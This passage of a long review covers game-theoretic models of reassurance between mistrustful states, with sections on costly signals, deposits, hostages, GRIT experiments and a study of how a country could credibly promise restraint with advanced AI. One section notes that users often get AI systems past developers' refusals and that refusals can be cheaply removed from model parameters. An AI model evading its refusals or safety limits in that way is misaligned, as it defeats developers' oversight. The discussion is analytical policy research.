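The width of the range is 4t² ÷ (1 − 2t), so halving trust leaves less than a quarter of it. Suppose two rivals are considering a treaty to scrap 1,000 missiles each, and the value of any deal is proportional to the number of missiles it covers. If trust is 1/4, an opening exchange of 500 to 1,000 missiles separates trustworthy from untrustworthy states. If trust is 0.1, the exchange has to cover 200 to 250. At 0.01, the only whole number that works is 20, and an untrustworthy state is then exactly indifferent to imitating. If the treaty covered 1,010 missiles instead, the range would be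 20.2 to 20.6, which contains no whole number.

Once trust reaches one half, the upper limit disappears, and a trustworthy state will cooperate in the opening exchange however much is at stake. Separation still requires α to be at least 2t, so the opening exchange has to matter at least as much as the main one. States that already trust each other fairly well can therefore exchange small courtesies for years without learning anything, since an untrustworthy partner would join in and wait for the main exchange.

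### Whether reassurance can start from any level of trust

Kydd claimed in 2005 that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided they find the right costly signals. His claim holds for the payoffs above because, whenever t is above zero, the largest stakes a trustworthy state will risk exceed the smallest that deter an impostor. According to Yoder and Haynes, later models in which power shifts between the exchanges also allow reassurance.

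In his earlier article, Kydd wrote that reassurance is possible if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. The standard payoffs meet this condition at every level of trust, but other plausible payoffs do not.

Even where the condition holds, the range may be too narrow for states to use, which is the Goldilocks problem described earlier. Evan Montgomery made this kind of objection in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006), and Rosato has pressed it since. Yoder and Haynes reply that very suspicious states just need smaller stakes.

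Judging by the table, the objection that suitable stakes are rare looks weak when trust is 1/3 but strong when it is 0.1. At 1/3, the largest suitable stakes are three times the smallest, so states can misjudge them badly and still succeed. At 0.1, a state that aims for the middle of the range, 0.225, will miss the range if its estimate is off by more than about 11%. Governments cannot value border posts or missile cuts that precisely for themselves, let alone for a rival. They must also choose from the gestures available, and a gesture small enough for very low trust may be hard to notice among routine changes in a rival's forces.

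A trustworthy state also gains little from the gesture at this level of trust, even with the stakes exactly right. With t at 0.1 and α at 0.225, the partner betrays nine gestures in ten, and the sender loses 0.225 each time. The tenth gesture brings the sender 2.45 over the two exchanges. The sender therefore averages about 0.04, compared with 0.02 for defecting at once. A 7% chance that the partner would overlook the gesture would be enough to deter the sender.

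The smallest stakes that make a gesture convincing depend on how likely an untrustworthy sender thinks it is that the receiver is trustworthy, and the receiver cannot observe this estimate. Suppose the receiver believes the estimate is 0.1 and accepts a gesture worth 0.225 as proof of good intent. If an untrustworthy sender's estimate is actually 0.15, it will imitate any gesture worth less than 0.3, including this one. This problem does not arise in Kydd's game because both states know the level of trust.

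The same stakes do not always work for both states. Suppose state A puts the chance that B is trustworthy at 0.1, while B puts the chance that A is trustworthy at 0.25. A's conduct is revealing if the stakes, α, are between 0.2 and 0.25, and B's if they are between 0.5 and 1, so no single value of α works for both. Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd also studied unequal trust and found that it did not change his main results. But for both of these states to reveal whether they are trustworthy in one exchange, A would have to risk less than B, and negotiators tend to agree more easily on equal concessions.

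The harm from the narrow range depends on why trust is low. If states judge the odds correctly and trust is 0.1, only one pair in a hundred consists of two trustworthy states, and only such pairs lose a partnership when no suitable gesture is available. But trust between two trustworthy states may also have fallen to 0.1 because of misread acts or poor intelligence. Both limits of the range depend on what states believe about each other, so the range is just as narrow for this pair, which has much more to lose if no suitable gesture is available.

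### Domestic policy as a signal

The range is narrow at low trust mainly because a trustworthy state is afraid of cooperating alone. A gesture that a rival could not exploit would remove much of that fear. Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026) that a state can make such gestures through its domestic policies. A government that cuts its arms is weaker if its rival does not do the same, but the rival can do little to make it regret freeing political prisoners.

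In a basic model similar to Kydd's, very suspicious states never cooperate, which seems to contradict his claim that reassurance can start from any level of trust. Part of the explanation is that the opening exchange in this model is always as important as the main one, so α is always 1. The table shows that even with the standard payoffs, trustworthy states will not risk stakes of 1 once trust is below 1/4.

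The payoffs also matter. In the article's illustrations, mutual cooperation is worth 1 and being cheated is worth −0.9, while exploiting a cooperator is worth 1.5 to an untrustworthy state and −0.1 to a trustworthy one. With equal trust and equal stakes, the types can separate only if trust is at least 0.3. If the states could choose any stakes, this minimum would fall only to about 0.17. Below that, an untrustworthy state will accept any risk that a trustworthy one will, because it gains more from a successful gesture (1.5 against 1). Kydd's claim holds under the standard payoffs because the two rewards are equal there. Reassurance from very low trust therefore requires both adjustable stakes and an untrustworthy state that values the later reward no more than a trustworthy one does.

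The model then adds what the article calls *independence* (β), the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a state's payoff from an act does not depend on what the other state does. β is near 0 for arms cuts and near 1 for welfare reform, whose costs and benefits fall almost entirely at home. A freer press lies in between, since a foreign power could use it to spread propaganda.

Suppose a fraction β of a state's payoff in the opening exchange is fixed at the level it would have if the partner cooperated, while the rest depends on what the partner does. With the standard payoffs, an untrustworthy state still gives up α by imitating a trustworthy one, because it dislikes the policy itself, so the smallest convincing stakes remain 2t. But a trustworthy state whose partner defects now loses only α(1 − 2β) by having cooperated, so it will accept larger stakes than before.

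| Trust (t) | Smallest convincing α | Largest α at β = 0 | At β = 0.25 | At β = 0.4 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 2.5 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 | 0.041 | 0.11 | no limit |

When β is at least one half, a trustworthy state would adopt the policy even if it were certain that its rival would defect. The stakes must still be large enough to convince the rival, but a trustworthy state would accept them however large they are. Deeply suspicious rivals therefore need not begin with tiny steps and may do better with a sweeping reform. The article applies this reasoning to Gorbachev's reforms inside the Soviet Union.

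A refusal also becomes more informative, because fear no longer gives trustworthy states a reason to act as untrustworthy ones do. A state that keeps its missiles can say it is afraid of being cheated, and a trustworthy state might well be, but a state cannot easily blame its rival when it keeps dissidents in prison.

All this assumes that states hostile abroad also dislike the reform at home. In practice the two are only loosely connected, and many domestic choices have no bearing on foreign policy. A hostile government might free its economy to pay for a larger army. Rosato's general doubt that a state's domestic character reveals its intentions applies here too. The model requires only a moderate correlation between domestic and foreign preferences, but an observer cannot use it to identify which reforms meet that condition. The answer depends partly on who the observer is. During the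 Cold War, a crackdown on local communists reassured Washington but would have alarmed Moscow.

A domestic act that is only loosely connected to trustworthiness can still be useful as a first step. If 70% of trustworthy governments and 30% of untrustworthy ones would free their political prisoners, seeing a rival do so raises trust from 0.1 to 0.07 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.21. This is too low for cooperation on anything important. But if both states gain this much trust, the range for an ordinary exchange of concessions widens from 0.2–0.25 to 0.41–0.70, nearly six times as wide. An arms agreement that was almost impossible to calibrate then becomes a realistic next step.

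### A first step by one side

In Kydd's separating pattern, both trustworthy states make their gestures simultaneously. The model of domestic policy also has an equilibrium in which one state goes first, knowing that the other will not reciprocate until later. State A is deeply suspicious and defects in the opening exchange whether or not it is trustworthy. State B still cooperates in that exchange if it is trustworthy. A then cooperates in the main exchange only if A is trustworthy and B cooperated in the opening one.

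Suppose B puts the chance that A is trustworthy at 0.6. If B is untrustworthy, a successful imitation would be worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the stakes must be at least 1.2 to deter it. If B is trustworthy, it expects 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 from cooperating in the main exchange. When β is 0, B is certain to lose the full stakes in the opening exchange, so it will not accept stakes above 0.8. No stakes satisfy both conditions, so a one-sided cut in arms would fail in this game. When β is 0.4, a trustworthy B loses only a fifth of the stakes and will accept anything up to 4. Any gesture with stakes between 1.2 and 4 then separates the types.

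For this to work, B's initial trust in A must be at least one half, because A's opening defection reveals nothing about its type and B enters the main exchange with its trust unchanged. But more trust also makes imitation more tempting, because an untrustworthy B is surer that A will cooperate and can be exploited. At a trust level of 0.9, the smallest stakes that make the gesture convincing rise from 1.2 to 1.8.

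The article's example is South Korea after the military coup of 1961. The United States doubted the coup's leader, Park Chung-hee, who had once had communist ties, and at first withheld official recognition and support. His government suppressed communists and pushed through economic reforms, which it wanted for its own reasons. Park visited the White House before the end of the year. His government could risk acting first because it expected American help once it had proved itself, and the United States risked very little by waiting.

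When the first step could be taken either by B alone or by both states together, A would rather take advantage of B's gesture before cooperating, while B would rather they moved together. Two trustworthy states may therefore agree that reassurance is worthwhile but disagree about who should begin.

### When a state does not know what will reassure

In every model discussed so far, both states know which act counts as cooperation, so an impostor only has to decide whether copying a trustworthy state is worthwhile. Haynes and Yoder (2020), in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, consider issues on which states may disagree about what counts as cooperation. For example, two allies may disagree about whether to confront a common rival or seek a settlement with it. The ally that favours confrontation will regard a hard line as cooperative, while the other will regard it as a threat to its interests.

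If the sender does not know which view the receiver holds, it does not know how to flatter the receiver. Suppose the sender is a government that favours a settlement and the receiver is its ally. Acting on its preference is worth 1 to the government, and being taken for a like-minded partner is worth 2. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the ally wants confrontation, a hard line brings it 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 on average and an honest policy brings 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, so it pretends to want confrontation too. If it puts the chance at 50%, pretending brings 1 and honesty brings 2, so it acts on its real preference. With these numbers, the government gains from pretending only if it is more than 75% sure that the ally wants confrontation.

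Haynes and Yoder conclude that mutual uncertainty can help states read each other, although most models treat it as an obstacle. Each state has little to gain by misrepresenting itself, so the other can learn quickly and accurately from its actions. Honest signals show incompatible partners that they disagree as clearly as they show trustworthy partners where they agree. The article's case study is the Sino-Soviet split, in which two communist allies became adversaries.

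The argument does not extend to Kydd's game, where every state wants its partner to cooperate and everyone knows what cooperating consists of, as with a treaty that limits missiles. An untrustworthy state therefore knows what good behaviour to copy, and only the cost of copying it can separate that state from a trustworthy one. Yoder and Haynes also tested their mechanism in the laboratory, in *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance* (2020).

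A suspicious government that wants to know whether an ally shares its broad aims may learn more by keeping its own preferences private, because an ally that knows them can behave as if it shares them. To test whether a rival will keep a bargain, however, the government must state what the bargain requires and set the opening stakes high enough that a rival planning to break it would rather do so at once.

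## Which kinds of cost make reassurance believable

Kydd's opening gesture reveals whether a state is trustworthy because an untrustworthy state loses more by making it, on average, than a trustworthy one does. Many expensive gestures lack this property. For example, giving a neighbour a billion dollars for a dam costs a government the same whether it wants peace or is preparing an attack.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a message costly. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. Fearon's version of tied hands relied on *audience costs*, the penalties a leader's own public imposes for a broken commitment.

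### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the state does later. A state incurs a sunk cost now, whatever it does afterwards, but incurs a tied-hands cost later, and only if it breaks its word. These two features can vary separately, so there are two other combinations. Quek named them *installment costs*, which a state incurs later whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which it incurs now but can recover by keeping its word.

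| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | A reassuring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | A government compensates a neighbour for damage in an old border war |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | It commits itself irrevocably to fund a joint monitoring station for twenty years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | It publicly promises to keep missiles away from the border, so that voters and allies will blame it if it does not |
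| Reducible | At once | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | It leaves money with a neutral bank, which returns it after ten years of compliance |

Most real acts involve more than one kind of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Mobilising troops is the usual example of a sunk cost, but it also ties the government's hands, because it improves the state's chances in a war and the public may object if the government backs down.

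Quek argues that installment costs lose some credibility because they lie in the future, and lose more if the sender might stop paying. A government that promises twenty years of funding could cancel it in the third year, so it may also need to tie its hands, for example by agreeing to a penalty for cancellation.

Quek's examples of reducible costs mostly concern threats. A state can pay part of the cost of a war in advance, or build bomb shelters to make the war less damaging. It can also raise taxes for defence and hope that voters will forgive it if war comes. Similar steps can support a promise of peace. A government can pay early for the inspection offices that a treaty will require. It can also convert a tank factory to make tractors, and it will recover the expense only if it keeps making them.

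The same spending can have opposite effects on threats and promises. Building bomb shelters, for example, makes a threat of war more believable and a promise of peace less so. Carl Spaatz, chief of staff of the US Air Force, argued that whether the Soviet Union was building shelters for its civilians could be one of the most important signs of its intentions.

### Why an expensive gesture can reveal nothing

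Suppose that before the main exchange in Kydd's game, each state can burn a sum of money, and that everyone takes a state that does so to be trustworthy. Its partner is trustworthy with probability t. In that case a trustworthy state gets 2, and an untrustworthy state also gets 2, by exploiting the partner. Being trusted is therefore worth 2t on average to both types, so both will burn any sum smaller than 2t and neither will burn a larger one. Burning money therefore doesn't distinguish the two types, except possibly at exactly 2t, where both are indifferent.

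A sunk cost can distinguish a trustworthy state from an untrustworthy one only if the trustworthy state gains more from being trusted. Threats often meet the equivalent condition. A state that cares a great deal about a province gains more than a bluffing state does if its rival backs down, so it will accept a higher sunk cost to be believed. With reassurance, the order is often reversed, because a state that plans to exploit its partner may gain the most from being trusted.

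A large enough prize for exploitation also defeats Kydd's gesture. Suppose an untrustworthy state gets G, instead of 2, for exploiting a cooperative partner in the main exchange. (This G is unrelated to the one in the earlier formula for the trust threshold.) Imitating a trustworthy state still costs α in the opening exchange, but it now brings in Gt on average. The untrustworthy state therefore declines to imitate only if

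α ≥ Gt.

The larger prize does not affect the trustworthy state's calculation. If trust is below one half, it still accepts stakes of up to 2t ÷ (1 − 2t). Some value of α satisfies both conditions only if Gt is no larger than this, which means that

G ≤ 2 ÷ (1 − 2t).

| Trust (t) | Largest α a trustworthy state will risk | Smallest α that deters imitation, G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 10 | Largest G that allows separation |
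|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.33 | 6 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.5 |

When trust is 1/3, the types can still separate with a prize three times the standard one, but when trust is 0.1, they cannot separate if the prize is more than 1.25 times the standard one.

Just above the limit, a gesture may still carry some information, because only some untrustworthy states imitate it. For example, if G is 7 and trust is 1/3, there is an equilibrium in which an opening exchange with α at 2 raises trust to about 0.58. Once trust reaches one half, the upper limit on stakes disappears, and separation is possible however large the prize. But with G at 10, separation would require an opening exchange at least five times as important as the main one, so the states would risk more in the test than in the main bargain.

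### When power will shift after the promise

Some writers expect advanced AI to give one country a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could get its way in every domain indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that this is possible, but they worry that rivals who feared it might attack the United States to prevent it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, they ask how the United States could credibly promise *restraint*, which they define as not threatening other countries' survival even if it had the power to.

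They identify two difficulties. The *power shift problem* is that a signal sent today has to remain convincing after the sender has become far stronger. How a country behaves while others can resist it may be a poor guide to how it will behave once they cannot. A penalty that looks severe now may also be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer.

The *type shift problem* is that the sender's intentions may change, as Jervis warned. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect the sender's leaders to become more aggressive as domination comes within reach.

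The four kinds of cost are tested in a series of short games. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses how costly a signal to send. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which harms both states. If B holds back, A acquires a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against B. Only an aggressive A gains by using it. If A does use it, B loses more than it would have in the war.

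Suppose war costs each side 4 and an aggressive A would gain 10 by using its advantage. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained A will pay up to 4, the amount it saves by avoiding war. An aggressive A saves the same 4 and also gains 10, so it will pay up to 14. Sunk costs therefore fail to reassure, because an aggressive state will pay any sum that a restrained one will. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

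This result depends on a restrained A gaining nothing from peace except the avoidance of war. If it also expected 12 from trade and joint research that an aggressive A did not value, it would accept a sunk cost of up to 16, and a cost of 15 would separate the types. Patell and Guest's argument against sunk costs is therefore strongest where exploitation is worth much more than an honest partnership.

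A can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it ever uses its advantage against B. Even an aggressive A will accept this arrangement, because it averts war and leaves A free to decide later whether exploitation is worth the penalty. B therefore learns nothing about A's type. But if the penalty is at least 10, neither type would gain by exploiting B, so B does not need to know which type it faces. A deposit of at least 10, which A recovers only if it leaves B alone, has the same effect.

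Patell and Guest find one exception, in which tied hands or a deposit do reveal A's type. It arises only if an aggressive A would prefer an immediate war to a peace in which it could not use its advantage, perhaps because it fears that B would catch up. A would then refuse a large enough penalty, at least 14 in this example, and its refusal would reveal its type.

In these games, a penalty and a deposit of the same size deter exploitation equally well. Patell and Guest still consider reducible costs among the more promising options, because the penalties that usually tie a state's hands may never arrive. Voters may not punish a leader who made the country stronger by breaking a promise to a foreign rival. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care. With a deposit, A gives something up before the temptation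 arises.

A deposit also has the disadvantage that A loses it if B attacks despite the promise, on top of bearing the cost of the war. Under a tied-hands arrangement, A would owe no penalty in that case.

In their last model, a restrained A may turn aggressive before it acquires its advantage, a change called type shift. If B would lose 20 by being exploited and 4 by fighting first, it holds back only if the chance of type shift is at most 20%. If B would lose 100 by being exploited, the limit is 4%.

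Patell and Guest present this as a way tied-hands signals can fail, but the calculation applies only to signals that work by revealing A's type. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive A will also deter a restrained A that later turns aggressive, unless its new leaders want domination more strongly than the penalty was designed to deter. Rivals who expect a government's character to change therefore have more reason to rely on its incentives than on evidence of its present intentions.

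### Removing the means or the incentive to exploit

A state that *signals* gives others evidence of what it wants, while a state that *commits* itself changes what it can do or what it would gain by doing it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction, which earlier scholars had often muddled. A successful signal raises trust, whereas a successful commitment lets the other state cooperate safely even if trust remains at 0.1.

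Some costly signals also reduce a state's ability to attack. If a state scraps landing craft, even a neighbour that dismisses the signal can count the remaining craft and see that an invasion would be harder.

The strongest commitments that Patell and Guest consider are *foreclosure guarantees*, acts that make later exploitation very difficult or impossible. A government might guarantee that its AI systems lack dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a decisive new weapon, or that they would refuse to use such capabilities even if the government asked. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would need no other reassurance about the future.

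Neither guarantee can currently be made with any confidence. Developers cannot make AI systems refuse reliably, and users often get them to do things that developers tried to prevent. A rival would have to confirm that every AI system it knew about was safe and that no secret ones existed, which might mean monitoring much of the country's computing hardware. It would also need to know that nobody had altered a system after inspection, since anyone with access to a model's parameters can often remove its refusals cheaply.

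Even a perfectly enforced limit on weapons design might not be enough, because ordinary scientific research can lead to weapons too. Broad limits on research would remove much of what makes AI useful.

An AI system without dangerous capabilities might also help build a successor that has them. Developers could try to make each system refuse to work on any successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this would make mistakes harder to correct, and that a government could use the same technique to make harmful principles permanent.

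*Active shields*, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if the rival could verify the restriction and the shields made up a large enough share of the arsenal. The owner must also be unable to trick them into detecting an attack that had not happened, and the rival must be unable to hide a real one from them. A simpler restriction, such as making a missile disable itself when it enters a certain country's airspace, may be easier to agree on and check, because the missile needs only to determine its location.

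Another proposal would leave a state able to attack but make the punishment automatic. A first strike might, for example, cut the power to the attacker's military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish, but a false alarm could trigger it, with disastrous results. If officials could stop the penalty, a powerful state might get them to stop it.

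### How much reassurance a rival needs

Most of these difficulties arise when a rival is certain that a decisive advantage is coming. Patell and Guest reply that real governments are likely to be much less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to acquire it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries.

In the earlier case, B would lose 20 if A exploited it and 4 by fighting first. If B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage, it attacks when it puts the chance that A is aggressive above 20%. But suppose B sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that A will acquire it. The chance that A will be able to exploit B is then 30%, so B attacks only if it puts the chance that A is aggressive above 67%. A weak signal could be enough to keep B's estimate below that level.

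The reply is less reassuring if B fears a much larger loss. If B would lose 100 by being exploited, the same doubts raise the threshold only from 4% to 13%.

A promise may also need to last only a limited time. If B expects to catch up within a few years, it needs confidence that A will show restraint only until then, so a deposit that would lose its value after ten years may be enough.

But an effort to reassure can reduce the uncertainty that made reassurance easier. Patell and Guest propose changing the rules for secret weapons programmes, among other near-term policies, but note that announcing the changes might suggest that new AI-derived weapons were close. If the announcement raised B's estimate of A's chance of gaining the advantage from 30% to 60%, B would attack if it saw at least a 33% chance that A was aggressive, down from 67%. The announcement would have to improve B's opinion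 of A's intentions enough to make up for this.

### Hostages and deposits

The theory of deposits grew out of work on hostages. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) retells an example from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book on bargaining. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. This makes the prisoner safer because the kidnapper can now hold the secret over him to keep him silent.

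In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) applied the idea to trade between firms. He distinguished credible commitments, which partners exchange to protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival. He wrote that both appear mainly alongside specialised, irreversible investments.

In Raub's simplest model, a hostage makes its giver keep a promise if the giver values it more than the gain from cheating. In the main exchange of Kydd's game, an untrustworthy state with a cooperative partner gets G by exploiting that partner and 1 by cooperating. A deposit serving as the hostage must therefore be worth more than G − 1 to that state, which is 1 for the standard prize of 2 and 9 for a prize of 10. This threshold does not depend on the level of trust. When trust is 0.1 and G is 10, no opening gesture can distinguish trustworthy states from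 untrustworthy ones, but a deposit of slightly more than 9 would make even a state known to be untrustworthy keep the bargain with a cooperative partner.

In that calculation, a state always loses its deposit if it cheats and never loses it if it is honest. Suppose instead that inspectors wrongly find a breach in 10% of honest cases but still catch every cheat. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by 90 percentage points, so the deposit must be at least 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10. A trustworthy state would lose a tenth of this, or 1, on average to false findings. It would still join, because it gets 2 from the bargain.

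If the inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the deposit must be at least 9 ÷ 0.4 = 22.5. A trustworthy state would then expect to lose 2.25 to false findings, which is more than the bargain is worth to it, so it would stay out. In Raub's fuller model, too, honest givers limit how valuable a hostage they will offer when they can lose it through bad luck. Deposits therefore work poorly where cheating is hard to detect and honest conduct can look like cheating.

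A deposit can also reveal the giver's type, but Raub finds that it does so only if arranging it disadvantages one type more than another. His example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. The purchase weakens his bargaining position if he hopes for an offer elsewhere, but not if he expects none. Similarly, leaving assets abroad might be easy for a state that means to keep a treaty but awkward for one that expects to need them in a war.

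The arrangement also depends on who holds the deposit. If the injured partner receives it after a breach, it serves as compensation, which Raub finds necessary when the risk of accidents is high. But a partner that stands to receive the money has a reason to allege a breach or refuse to return the deposit. Williamson later called this the *expropriation hazard*.

A pledge that is valuable to the giver but worthless to the holder, such as a child held hostage at a foreign court, reduces the danger that the holder will keep it for its own value. However, it doesn't compensate the holder if the giver breaks the agreement, and the holder may misjudge how much the giver values it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of King Stephen of England, who held a son of the nobleman John Marshal. The arrangement failed because Stephen had overestimated how much the boy was worth to his father.

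Patell and Guest propose that the United States could place assets in *escrow* with a neutral third party, which would hold them and return them only if the country kept its promise. A neutral party has less reason to invent a breach. A state with overwhelming power might seize the assets back, but the holder could make this harder by destroying them as soon as it detected an attack. The attacker would then have to strike the holder and its victim at the same time.

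The size of the deposit is harder to settle. It must exceed what a state could gain from exploitation after AI has changed the economy, and no government is likely to hand over that much today. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

A deposit also stops working when the holder returns it. If the United States could recover its assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. The holder could release the deposit in stages, but what remained would always have to be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise.

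One alternative is to choose an asset that its owner can use while someone else controls it, such as computer chips held abroad, so that it never has to be returned. Another is to return the deposit several years after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI capability, giving its rivals time to catch up or negotiate a more lasting settlement.

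## What laboratory and survey experiments found

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side could begin to reverse an arms race without waiting for a treaty. He called his programme GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Under GRIT, a government first declares that it wants to reduce tension. It then announces a small concession, carries it out and invites the other side to reciprocate. If the other side does, the next concession can be riskier. The government varies the kind of concession and always keeps enough force to retaliate if the other side takes advantage. In a 1980 revision, Osgood put more weight on protecting the side that goes first.

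*Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay from the 1960s, describes a similar strategy. A government explains its plans to the enemy in advance to make them less frightening, and does not raise military spending in anticipation of an attack. It urges the enemy to do the same but does not insist, and it avoids any concession too large for the enemy to reciprocate.

GRIT resembles Kydd's opening exchange repeated at rising stakes, except that one side moves first and announces each concession. In Kydd's terms the announcements are cheap talk, and the first concessions may be too small to reveal anything. But the other side can check each announcement against the act that follows, so a government can build a record of keeping its word. An untrustworthy government could build the same record while the concessions stay small, so the risk has to rise.

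### Playing against a programmed partner

Psychologists tested GRIT by having people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University worked on several of these tests. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) reports one in which 32 groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of four strategies. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of intent, announced specific choices and retaliated to some extent when a participant exploited it. A second opponent also made announcements, but its announcements were deceptive. A third played *tit-for-tat*, copying the participant's last move, and never communicated. The fourth cooperated half the time.

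GRIT drew more cooperation than the other strategies, from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, all four strategies cooperated every time without announcing it, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. Its effect may have worn off once the announcements stopped, or the other strategies may have caught up by cooperating steadily. In another test, which varied the order of moves, GRIT kept its advantage over a control strategy in the last rounds, even though the opponent had stopped retaliating. It also worked when participants moved second and could most easily exploit the opponent's cooperation.

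Tit-for-tat lacked both GRIT's announcements and its unprompted concessions, so Lindskold and Collins's comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, separated them. He told 80 participants that they were in an arms race and gave them six choices a round instead of two. Half faced a GRIT opponent and half a tit-for-tat opponent, and in each half the opponent communicated with some participants but not others. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication drew the most. Communication also made participants less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent.

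GRIT seems to work even on people who are not already inclined to cooperate. In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) sorted 87 participants into cooperators and competitors. Each participant played ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time, then ten more in which the opponent switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. In a final ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated, the cooperators were somewhat more cooperative than the competitors.

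When Lindskold and colleagues questioned the participants afterwards, competitors thought people in general were more competitive and less truthful than cooperators did. Kydd's game assumes that both types start with the same trust. If untrustworthy states are more cynical than trustworthy ones, reassurance becomes easier, because a state that expects few trustworthy partners has less to gain by posing as trustworthy. Suppose trustworthy states put the chance of a trustworthy partner at 1/3, but untrustworthy states put it at 1/5. The smallest stakes that deter untrustworthy states from imitating trustworthy ones then fall from 0.67 to 0.4, while a trustworthy state will still risk up to 2. However, a questionnaire given to 87 people is weak evidence that this applies to governments.

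### How much to retaliate

Constant cooperation also did badly in other experiments. *Elicitation of Cooperation by Retaliatory and Nonretaliatory Strategies in a Mixed-Motive Game* (1973) compared opponents that retaliated heavily, lightly or not at all. Light retaliation drew the most cooperation and no retaliation the least, and the differences grew as play went on. A partner that always cooperates gives the other player no reason to stop exploiting it.

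GRIT includes some retaliation, but Betz's participants still took advantage of the GRIT opponent more often than of the tit-for-tat one. He concluded that GRIT might need modifying. In a later experiment with 120 participants, adding tit-for-tat to GRIT worked no better than GRIT alone.

The size of a retaliation may also affect how well later promises work, though perhaps only briefly. In one experiment, an opponent answered a participant's penalty with an equal penalty, an unequal one or none, and then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. At first, participants cooperated more after equal retaliation than after unequal retaliation, but the promises worked about as well after no retaliation as after equal retaliation. The advantage of equal retaliation then faded. The experimenters suspected this happened because the opponent did nothing when participants exploited its promised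 cooperation.

Patchen's *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987) reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of relations between countries. Both suggested that it is generally effective to reciprocate an adversary's actions, and to add unilateral concessions when the two sides are stuck in mutual competition. This fits the model of misread acts, in which two trustworthy states can stay in conflict because neither will take the first step.

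These experiments show that GRIT can draw cooperation from people who have reason to exploit it, but they provide less evidence about trust. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, every participant would gain by exploiting the opponent, so in terms of money every participant was an untrustworthy type. Many cooperated anyway, plausibly because they had up to thirty rounds with an opponent that would respond to what they did. Participants could learn the opponent's rule and profit from it without forming any view of its motives, and the opponent was a programme, which had none. To test whether people can tell trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones, experimenters needed a game that contained both.

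### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes built a game from Kydd's model. They ran 18 sessions in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. Each session had 24 to 43 plays of the game, for a total of 8,046 observations.

For each play, a computer paired participants at random and made each one either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Participants knew their own type, but knew only the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The computer also chose the first-round stakes, α, from six values between 0.2 and 2.

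In the main exchange, players earned a dollar for the outcome their type liked best, 67 cents for the second best, 33 cents for the third and nothing for the worst. These amounts come from adding 1 to each payoff in the report's first two tables and dividing by 3, which does not change the model's predictions. A player who cooperated when the other did not therefore earned nothing, rather than taking the loss shown in the tables.

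After the opening exchange, each player saw what the other had done and guessed the other's type. A correct guess earned 50 cents. Players also stated how confident they were, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. They then played the main exchange.

Kydd's model makes a prediction for each of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

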